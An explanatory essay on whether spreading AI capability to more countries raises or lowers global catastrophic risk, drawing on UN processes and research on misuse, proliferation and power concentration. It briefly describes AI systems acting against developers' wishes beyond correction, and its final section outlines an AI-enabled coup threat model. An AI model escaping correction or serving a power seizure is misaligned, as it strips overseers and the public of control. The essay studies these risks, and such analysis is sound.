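# Does spreading AI capability to more countries raise or lower global catastrophic risk?

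## The question, its terms and its place at the United Nations

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments, United Nations bodies and the companies themselves disagree about whether spreading that capability to more countries would make a global catastrophe more or less likely. Some expect it to help dangerous actors do harm and to spread faster than oversight can keep up, while others expect it to strengthen defences, win support for common rules and remove reasons for an AI race.

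Global catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a scale that seriously damages human wellbeing worldwide. At a UN summit in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Such a hack could do a small country serious damage and still be a local harm, though the same attack on banks everywhere at once might be a global one.

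Diffusion is a neutral term for the spread of AI to more countries by any route, whether trade, aid, open release or theft. Proliferation is the part of diffusion that worries security officials, in which capabilities that could cause mass harm reach actors who might use them that way. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Using a model is different from being able to build one. A health ministry that subscribes to a chatbot can use a model but is no closer to building its own. Most aid pays for use, and almost none transfers the ability to build frontier models.

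### Four channels of risk

AI could cause a global catastrophe through deliberate misuse, through accident or loss of control, through conflict and racing between states, or through the concentration of power.

In deliberate misuse, a person, group or government uses AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking the computers that run power and water supplies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign text, lists engineered pandemics first among the risks that AI could escalate. The key measure is uplift, the ability to cause harm that an actor gains from AI beyond what other tools provide. A model that repeats what a library book explains gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. The adaptation buffer is the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders can use this time to patch software or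 prepare vaccines, and spreading the capability is less dangerous after they have done so.

Accidents and loss of control require no bad intent. An operator may trust a system with a task it cannot do safely, or a system may act against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot correct. *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reports a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that AI might do catastrophic harm, either by itself or through deliberate misuse. If more countries run powerful systems, there are more chances for somebody to be careless, but also more people looking for faults.

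States may also use AI in war, strike early because they fear a rival's AI, or drop precautions to keep up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the leading competitors in September 2026 that the world "cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026). Spreading AI capability might bring more countries into that race, or it might persuade some that they need not enter it.

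Diffusion looks most clearly helpful in reducing the risk of concentrated power. A government or company with far stronger AI than anyone else could gain power that nobody else can check or take back. Guterres said in Barbados that power was already moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons", and that two countries and a limited number of companies held the capacity to weaponise AI, allAfrica reported. But the effect on this risk depends on the form diffusion takes. If a country runs its hospitals and tax office on a foreign company's model, it gains access to AI but also gives the company leverage over it.

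The answer therefore has to be a net effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over a decade a transfer adds one chance in a thousand of catastrophic misuse and removes two chances in a thousand of a catastrophic seizure of power. The transfer lowers the total risk, even if its critics are right about misuse. The real effect is harder to calculate, because the channels affect one another (a race makes accidents more likely) and because the transfer should be compared with what would have spread anyway. A transfer that brings a capability to a country six months early changes the risk mainly during those six months.

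Nobody has reliable numbers for such a sum. Le Poidevin, reporting the panel's findings for Reuters in July 2026, wrote that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding of it, which left no guarantee against catastrophic harm. That uncertainty does not by itself favour either camp, but it means that a confident estimate of the net effect, in either direction, needs more support than a list of possible harms or benefits.

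### Five things that can spread

"AI capability" covers at least five different goods, and the giver keeps a different degree of control over each.

Hosted access is the use of a model that stays on its provider's computers, where the provider can watch, limit or end that use. This access can end abruptly, as it did in June 2026. On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the American company Anthropic that export controls would cover its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all locations outside the United States and for foreign persons, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, including Americans. The Commerce Department removed the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Foreign users had lost the models for eighteen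 days over a dispute they had no part in. A provider can also limit access more selectively through restricted release, giving a model only to vetted users because it judges the capabilities dangerous.

Suppliers of hosted AI models can withdraw access, which reassures them but troubles recipients. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, argued in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the US government's readiness to withdraw the best American models from all foreign use had undercut its programme for exporting them. Mottley wanted buyers to have an off switch too, so that her government could cut off a company's models in an emergency, and she wanted it to be "a condition of the sale".

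An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Even if DeepSeek took down its own copy, it could not recall the others, see what people do with them, or stop someone from retraining the model to answer requests it once refused. A developer can control an open-weight model only before release, by deciding what to leave out of the training data, how long to test, and whether to publish.

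Capacity building is aid that gives a country the means to use and govern AI, usually skills, data and institutions but sometimes compute or tools. One example is a UN-backed network for exchanging expertise. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* listed 14 countries that had nominated institutions to the network, including Brazil, China, India and Kenya. By November 2026 the network had 27 centres of excellence in five regions, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *غوتيريش يدعو لإطار دولي ورقابة مستقلة لإدارة مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

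The ability to test models belongs in this category, and it is scarce. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the Barbados summit that many countries could neither test models developed elsewhere nor prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He put the number of incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). A donor that stops funding training courses cannot take back what graduates have already learned. This is no cause for alarm for most of what the courses teach, but it deserves more thought when they teach people to probe a model for dangerous abilities, since somebody who can find those abilities may also be able to use them.

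Compute means the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Suppliers keep more control if they own the machines and rent out time on them, because they can refuse a customer or switch off a job. Once they have sold chips abroad, they can refuse further orders and replacement parts but will find it hard to get the chips back. Governments have long focused on controlling hardware. DW noted that until the order against Anthropic, US export controls had mainly targeted chips rather than foreign access to models.

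The ability to train frontier models requires enormous amounts of compute, as well as data, money and engineers who know how to make a very large training run succeed. The owner of an open-weight model can adapt it, but having the model is not enough to produce its successor. China is the clearest example of a second country gaining this ability, which it did not get through aid. During the dispute over Fable 5, the think tank CEPA judged that Chinese systems would probably match that model within months, and pointed out that they were entirely outside American export controls. Another government can slow such a country by withholding chips, but that does not remove its know-how.

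Those five run roughly from using AI to building it, but the giver's control does not decrease steadily from first to last. Open weights, the second, are the hardest to take back, while the owner of rented compute, the fourth, keeps considerable control over it. Real programmes also combine them. The American AI Exports program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, bundles infrastructure, tools and models into ready-made systems for allies. Benefit sharing is an even looser term for deliberate efforts to widen international access to AI's gains by sharing resources, access to models or money, so a government that promises it may mean any of the five, or only money.

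### How the question reached the United Nations

Guterres convened an advisory body on AI in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every country. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, their September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation and AI governance. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325.

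Neither the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance has regulatory power. The panel has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, its job is to assess evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI each year, without prescribing policy. In the Global Dialogue, governments discuss that evidence with companies, researchers and civil society.

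The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to govern well but may have no time to use it if they wait until it is conclusive. According to The Next Web's (2026) summary of the findings, poorer countries risk being unable to build, inspect or audit systems on which they increasingly depend. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence.

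The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states invited. More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities need not conflict, since a country that can test models is both more capable and, other things equal, safer. They conflict if the capability arrives well before the safeguards, and the rankings cannot show how often that would happen. Tanner and colleagues also summarise a follow-up meeting, where some participants complained that the Geneva discussion had stayed abstract.

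The UN and Barbados then held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome and kept military AI off the agenda. Xinhua's 谭 (2026) reports in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that more than 250 delegates attended from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society. Mottley told the delegates that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

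The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Its main request, Xinhua reported, is for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Speaking to journalists at the close, Guterres also called on member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to develop it within a year. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, along with support so that every country could put these into practice. Gill had explained beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety infrastructure, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Guterres has separately proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building.

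These requests would spread skills, institutions and testing, with a modest amount of compute if the regional pools come about. The reported requests don't include the release of open weights or help with training frontier models, though Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. The speakers also disagreed about speed. Guterres said the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, acknowledged in a video message that AI was in some ways outpacing safety, but also said that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South.

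Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the work on a framework will fall to a successor. The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet mandated any meetings after that.

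## The case that spreading AI capability raises the risk

The case that spreading AI capability raises catastrophic risk rests on four claims: some AI capabilities could let a few people do mass harm; a small share of people would use them that way; wider access puts them within reach of more such people; and defences may not keep up. If all four are true, the total risk can rise even if almost every country that gains these capabilities is peaceful and can be trusted.

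### Easy weapons and the few who would use them

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a history in which nuclear weapons were easy to make. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but somebody would have leaked the secret, and nobody could have collected all the world's glass. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

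Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Three features of the present world create the danger. States cannot reliably stop a small group from preparing a crime in secret, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Some actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them, so the threat of punishment does not stop them.

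The more damage a weapon does in one use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough. Some groups have been willing to try, including al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

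Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a comment on an early version of Bostrom's paper, doubted that mass destruction is getting easier and warned against relying too much on governance. That warning is a serious one because Bostrom's general remedy is surveillance good enough to catch anyone preparing an act of mass destruction and global governance strong enough to bind every state. Bostrom accepts that such a system could help a despot. It would lower the risk from misuse but might raise the risk from concentrated power.

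AI could make some hard-to-build weapons easier to produce. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, uses the cult Aum Shinrikyo as its example. The cult had limited expertise, yet its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. An AI system that could guide such a group through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and spreading it would supply much of the knowledge the cult lacked. How much current models help an attacker is a separate, empirical question.

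Hendrycks and his co-authors also think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, the two fields that worry them most. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen, which copies itself in the meantime. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws open for years, because they cannot shut the system down or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to close every flaw, since an attacker needs only one. Software that gets frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

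They therefore argue that governments should let a dual-use technology spread widely if it favours defence, and limit it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attack but the harm would stay local, they consider the answer debatable. This rule applies to each capability separately, so it isn't an argument against spreading AI in general. For example, a model that finds software flaws might help defenders more when the target is a browser, but help attackers more when it is a waterworks.

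### When nobody means harm

Wider access also gives more people the chance to make a disastrous mistake in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied groups in which everyone wants the common good and any member can act alone.

If five laboratories each hold a copy of the same powerful biology model, any one of them can publish its weights and the others cannot undo it, so the most optimistic laboratory can decide for all of them. Suppose publication would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. The laboratories don't know this, and their honest estimates are −2.1, −1.6, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.3. The average, −0.94, is nearly right, and four laboratories keep the model to themselves. The fifth publishes because it expects publication to do slightly more good than harm.

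This is the unilateralist's curse. If each of N agents independently has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one acts is 1−(1−p)^N. In the paper's main model, agents' estimates of an act's value vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so when the true value is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly acting. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four agents and about 97% with twenty.

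The paper gives a real example of weapons knowledge spreading. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War. They pieced the mechanism together and published it because they judged that the benefit outweighed the harm of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa get the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to know whether this was a mistake.

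For AI, the unilateralist's curse applies most clearly to publishing weights, which is irreversible. The risk there depends on how many organisations can build or obtain a dangerous model and release it. Adding a million customers to a hosted service does not change that number. National laws only partly solve the problem, because the country most optimistic about a release will be the one to allow it.

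The paper's remedy is for agents to keep the capability but hold back from using it. They can pool their evidence, take a vote, or demand a wider margin of benefit before acting alone. American microbiologists similarly paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines. But this works only among people who care about the common good, so it offers no protection against the apocalyptic residual.

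Two papers criticize the idea. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly assume the curse afflicts every kind of agent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had already shown that a sufficiently rational agent can allow for it, though they doubted that real people could do the calculation. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on their concession that a rule of conformity might have done badly in the past, when mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. That record is a good reason to tolerate lone action when a mistake would be survivable, but a weaker reason to tolerate the release of something that could kill millions and cannot be taken back.

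The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse. When everyone must agree, one member can block a useful step, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. A large group of AI powers might therefore be prone both to reckless releases and to deadlock over rules to prevent them.

### The arithmetic of many actors

The same formula can cover malice and accident as well as bad judgement. Let n be the number of actors who hold a dangerous capability, and p the chance that each one causes a catastrophe in a given year. If the actors are independent, the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe that year is (1−p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1−(1−p)^n. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p.

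| Actors (n) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | about 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 9.5% |
| 200 | 0.05% | about 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | above 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | about 99.3% |

Going from ten actors to a hundred multiplies the risk by more than nine, even if no actor becomes more dangerous. Halving each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe offsets doubling the number of actors, so two hundred actors at 0.05% pose the same risk as a hundred at 0.1%. In principle, a programme that doubles the number of holders could therefore leave the risk unchanged if it also brings better safeguards, but those safeguards have to reach the existing holders too. If the hundred newcomers are at 0.05% and the original hundred stay at 0.1%, the total risk rises to about 14%.

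In the last two rows, with ten thousand actors, a catastrophe is almost certain, and halving p or doubling n would barely change the risk. A transfer therefore matters most while few actors have the capability, and giving one more country a capability that is already widespread adds little risk.

Bostrom argues that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual") would reduce the risk from easily made weapons by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows, even to within several orders of magnitude, how many such people it would take. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of people with access would probably add only modestly to the risk. A thousandfold increase, which publishing a model's weights might bring, could add much more.

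Each part of the formula can mislead, starting with n, which is the number of actors, not countries. A ministry that uses a hosted model adds a few officials to n, and the provider can watch them. A company that publishes weights in California adds actors in every country, including the United States. Even for nuclear weapons, the number of states that have them is a poor guide to the number of people who could use them. Bostrom cites former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg's claim that, for much of the Cold War, the United States delegated launch authority several levels down its chain of command. During the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

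Actors are also not independent. Suppose a hundred organisations run copies of one model with a hidden fault, and the fault appears either in all of them or in none. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 0.1%, instead of the 9.5% it would be if the copies failed independently, but the catastrophe would strike in a hundred places at once. Actors can also raise the risk by influencing each other. Bostrom expects that a first successful attack would give other people the idea. It might equally frighten governments into preventing a second.

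The largest problem is that p varies enormously between actors. In the earlier example, a hundred actors at 0.1% each produce a total risk of about 9.5%. Adding fifty very careful actors at 0.001% each raises that total by about 0.05 percentage points, while adding one reckless actor at 5% raises it to 14%. On these numbers, who gets a capability matters far more than how many do, and a government that refused all fifty-one newcomers would get almost all of the safety benefit from refusing the reckless one. The case for caution is therefore mainly a case for distinguishing reckless recipients from careful ones, which is harder than counting them.

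### Whom these authors would keep out

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "rogue actors" for "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They think that the great powers can deter one another, partly by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for domination. They consider terrorists less predictable, so their strategy is to limit what terrorists can do. Their definition of rogue actors doesn't cover a developing country that nobody regards as a pariah, however poor it is. They would let several "responsible states" keep weapons-capable models, which they prefer to a monopoly or to giving everyone the weights. Which countries have these models would then depend largely on who decides which states are responsible.

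Their nonproliferation plan has three parts. Governments would track advanced AI chips through licences and inspections, and the chips could check their own location and switch off if moved to a forbidden country. Companies would protect model weights well enough to keep out well-funded terrorists and disloyal staff. Developers would train public models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive help, such as virologists. They also want an international ban, applying equally to American companies, on publishing the weights of any model as good as an expert virologist.

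In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) focus mainly on restricting individuals and organisations. They suggest that developers could check users against lists of known scammers and potential terrorists, and against the US Entity List, which restricts exports to listed foreign parties. They also discuss the US controls on chips for China, which apply to a whole country. In their account, the US government imposed these controls because it expected what it regards as misuse, such as surveillance and human rights abuses, and doubted that it could intervene later.

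That explanation follows from their general test. Misuse has three stages: somebody gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and faces the consequences. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the two later stages, through measures such as spam filters or criminal penalties, because people can then see what the user is doing. Restricting the capability itself becomes more justified as the potential harm grows, as later measures look less adequate, and as it becomes possible to stop misuse without stopping much legitimate use. Their summary for a wider audience, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, says that some or all of these conditions should hold.

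They also express the trade-off as a product of two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of use. The second is the share of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of the value that it loses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misuse of a model does twice as much harm as its use does good. Screening customers in a way that prevents half the harm and loses 5% of the value scores 2 × 10, or 20. Refusing service to a whole region might prevent 10% of the harm and lose 30% of the value, which scores about 0.7. A score below 1 means that the restriction loses more value than it prevents in harm. The example shows why a blanket ban on countries is hard to justify if a provider can screen customers instead. With a much more harmful capability, even the regional ban would score above 1.

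Toxic chemicals come closer to meeting the three conditions. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that made MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, avoid poisons. Within a few hours, the program, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that developers should host such programs, filter out the worst results and let approved researchers apply for exceptions. They add that controls on making the chemicals probably matter more, since a listed molecule cannot hurt anyone until somebody produces it. Chip controls would not have prevented this work, because it needed only an old laptop.

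Bostrom worries about states that fail to police what happens inside their borders. Even a rich, well-run state could fail in this way. His example is a state with otherwise admirable institutions that refuses intrusive surveillance because it values freedom or privacy. For biotechnology, he suggests something close to hosted access, in which a few closely monitored companies would make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines.

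### When a trusted recipient cannot keep what it has

None of these authors argues against developing countries as such having AI capability. Their arguments can still count against giving it to a trustworthy government, because that government may be unable to keep it from others. A thief who copies a model's weights can do whatever the downloader of an open-weight model can. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how weights could be stolen through hacking, a bribed or idealistic employee, or officials who pressure a researcher travelling abroad. Chips are harder to move, but they can also be diverted. Hendrycks and his co-authors give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and secretly sends them on to China. The unauthorised recipient in this example is a great power, so controls they justify by pointing to terrorists would also serve a rivalry between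 states.

The formula for many actors also applies to leaks. If each site that stores a model's weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with five independent sites and 33% with twenty. One theft may be enough to put the model within everyone's reach. This is a serious objection to storing copies of dangerous weights in many countries, even friendly ones. It is a much weaker objection to hosted access and has almost no bearing on teaching officials to write AI policy.

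AI models leak easily, which also counts against relying on denial. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, found AI much harder to contain than nuclear technology. A state can run a nuclear power station without making bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can distinguish civil from military work. AI has no such clear line, because the model that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. A model can also be copied without attracting the attention that moving reactors or centrifuges across a border would. Private firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so no state has the kind of monopoly that the first nuclear powers had. Klyman and Piliero accept that governments can restrict the most powerful chips, but they think preventing a model's spread once it exists will be next to impossible, and they put more weight on agreements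 about how states behave.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect to stop the spread for good either. They consider it implausible that even American companies could secure themselves against the most capable states, and describe nonproliferation as a way to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Bostrom similarly thinks that screening helps most in the early years, when a dangerous technique still requires rare skills or equipment. Delay can be valuable even if some people get round the restriction, since, as Anderljung and Hazell note, it is still better for fewer people to be able to cause harm. But its value depends on what defenders do with the time, and some defenders are in the countries waiting for access.

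## The case that spreading AI capability lowers the risk

People who expect wider access to make the world safer give four reasons. States may be more likely to follow global rules that they helped write and benefit from. Many capable defenders may stop attacks that would overwhelm a few. States with reliable access have less reason to rush to build rival systems. And if several countries hold advanced AI, no single government or company can easily use it to dominate the rest. These reasons are independent, and each supports sharing different things.

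### Rules that states helped to write

A global limit on dangerous AI would need help from many governments, for instance to inspect data centres, report accidents or refuse to host a banned project. The legitimacy argument is that governments help more willingly when they had a say in the rules and benefit from them. Most have so far had little say and little benefit, so giving them more of both would strengthen the rules and thereby lower the risk.

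Developing-country governments make this argument most often. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the UN's main bloc of developing countries, told the Global Dialogue in July that AI governance "cannot succeed if it is shaped only by those who already possess" the most advanced technology. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that discussions of AI governance are "legitimate only if they enable the Global South to participate substantively". Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often lack "the opportunity to share perspective in the rules that affect them". Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the July meeting had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reported.

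The argument most needs evidence for its premise that a government given a say and a share will obey even when obeying requires sacrifice. An obvious objection is that the United States and China build almost all frontier models, and giving the other 191 UN members a say and a share does not bind either of them. Pressure might also work better than goodwill. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the Bridgetown summit that companies and countries should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets.

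Giving states a say in the rules also requires no transfer of technology. Only the other half of the argument, that states must also gain something, is a reason to spread AI. The Group of 77 wants both, and insists that safety principles come with "concrete support" so that every country can apply them.

### Fairness and development

Most of these governments base their case mainly on development rather than catastrophic risk. The Group of 77 and the South Centre both call AI "first and foremost" a development issue. They want money, infrastructure, skills and a part in setting standards to improve their people's lives, and a safer world would be a side benefit. The South Centre also asks for mandatory technology transfer, more open-source AI and national control over training data.

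Two civil society coalitions from developing countries go further. The Global Digital Justice Forum has 45 member organisations and the Global South Alliance has 26 (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, 2026). In a joint statement published by the African digital policy group CIPESA (2026), they declared that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". They object that a handful of American and Chinese companies profit from the South's cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water while its people have no power over the result. They propose a "CERN for AI", a publicly owned network of computing and research centres that innovators in developing countries could use.

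The two coalitions, however, call for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that threaten human rights, including spyware, remote biometric recognition and autonomous weapons. Their statement does not mention engineered pandemics or loss of control. In a separate submission, *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks for regional centres to audit AI systems. People worried about catastrophe would also like such centres, but the Alliance gives "a fairer redistribution of power" as the purpose.

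Mottley uses both kinds of argument. According to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), she told reporters in Bridgetown that unguarded AI, left to "move on its own", would threaten national security. Xinhua reports that she also said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

The difference matters because a government might still reasonably think that its people were owed better hospitals and schools even if sharing AI made a catastrophe slightly more likely. But the unfairness of the present distribution is not evidence that a fairer one would be safer, so anyone who cites these statements to argue that it would be safer also has to explain why.

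### More defenders

According to the resilience argument, attackers will sooner or later obtain dangerous capabilities, whatever governments do. Defenders with capable AI can find and repair weaknesses first, and defenders in many places will notice weaknesses that a few companies miss. The world is therefore safer if many people can defend themselves before the attackers are ready. Gill, the UN technology envoy, said before the Bridgetown summit that "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there" (Global Issues).

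The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies the argument to Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, so that they could repair critical systems first. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, accepts that this may have been right for the first model of its kind, but wants governments to invest in "resilience rather than restriction" from now on. It cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months, so anyone might be able to download the equivalent of Mythos within a year. That leaves little time to repair systems, and the think tank thinks the US government is wasting it on restricting access.

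Local defenders may also notice problems that distant ones miss. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. A tester in Nairobi is also more likely than one in San Francisco to catch a scam that runs through East African mobile money, which safeguards built elsewhere may not recognise.

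How much extra defenders help depends on the threat. Suppose ten independent teams examine the same program, and each has a 20% chance of finding a certain flaw before an attacker does. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, and a single patch can then protect everyone who installs it. A contagious germ, however, can spread widely if just one country fails to contain it. If ten countries each have an independent 90% chance of containing an outbreak, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Extra defenders are therefore useful almost anywhere when the threat is a software flaw, but help against germs should go to the country with the weakest defences.

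All this assumes that people who get access will use it to repair flaws faster than attackers use it to exploit them, and that assumption most needs evidence. The first objection is that a release that equips defenders also equips attackers. The Stimson Center itself points out that Mythos finds flaws but does not solve the problem of patching them. The center's main remedy, faster patching, would not require anyone to share a dangerous model.

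### What excluded states might do

Governments regard AI as vital to their economies and security, so one that is shut out of foreign models, or cannot count on them, will also look for a system that nobody can take away. If it rushes to build its own, it may neglect safety. Reliable access would remove the motive, and with it some of the danger. This is the resentment argument, although fear probably motivates governments as much as resentment does.

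The Stimson Center makes part of this case, warning that some countries may respond to the June export order by switching to other suppliers, probably Chinese ones. But switching suppliers is not the same as joining an AI race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper about how the United States might reassure its rivals, describes a more alarming possibility. If adversaries believed that sole American possession of powerful AI threatened their existence as sovereign states, they might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. This argument concerns armed rivals who fear domination, however, and cheaper AI subscriptions for Barbados would not reassure them.

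This argument rests on the doubtful premise that exclusion causes the hurried building, which ambition, prestige or fear of a neighbour might have caused anyway. Few excluded countries could build a frontier model however angry they were, and those that could would probably want their own in any case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that the impulse towards national AI is a miscalibrated reflex that leaves such states on a "permanent periphery". If Leicht is right, exclusion may produce many expensive, second-rate national projects, which would waste money but hardly cause a catastrophe.

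### Power in too few hands

The UN's scientific panel warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". This warning alone doesn't show that concentration could lead to catastrophe. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, that argument also has to explain how their influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

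Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, give the most detailed explanation. They have in mind future AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. Extended from coups to relations between countries, their reasoning goes like this:

1. Very few organisations can build the most capable AI, and their number may fall.
2. Once AI systems can do AI research, the leading organisation may pull far ahead.
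3. AI systems could replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers now need.
4. Whoever controls the leading systems could therefore seize a state and, if it is a leading state, dominate the others.
5. Only outsiders with comparable AI could prevent or reverse this.

So spreading advanced AI among independent holders lowers the chance of lasting domination.

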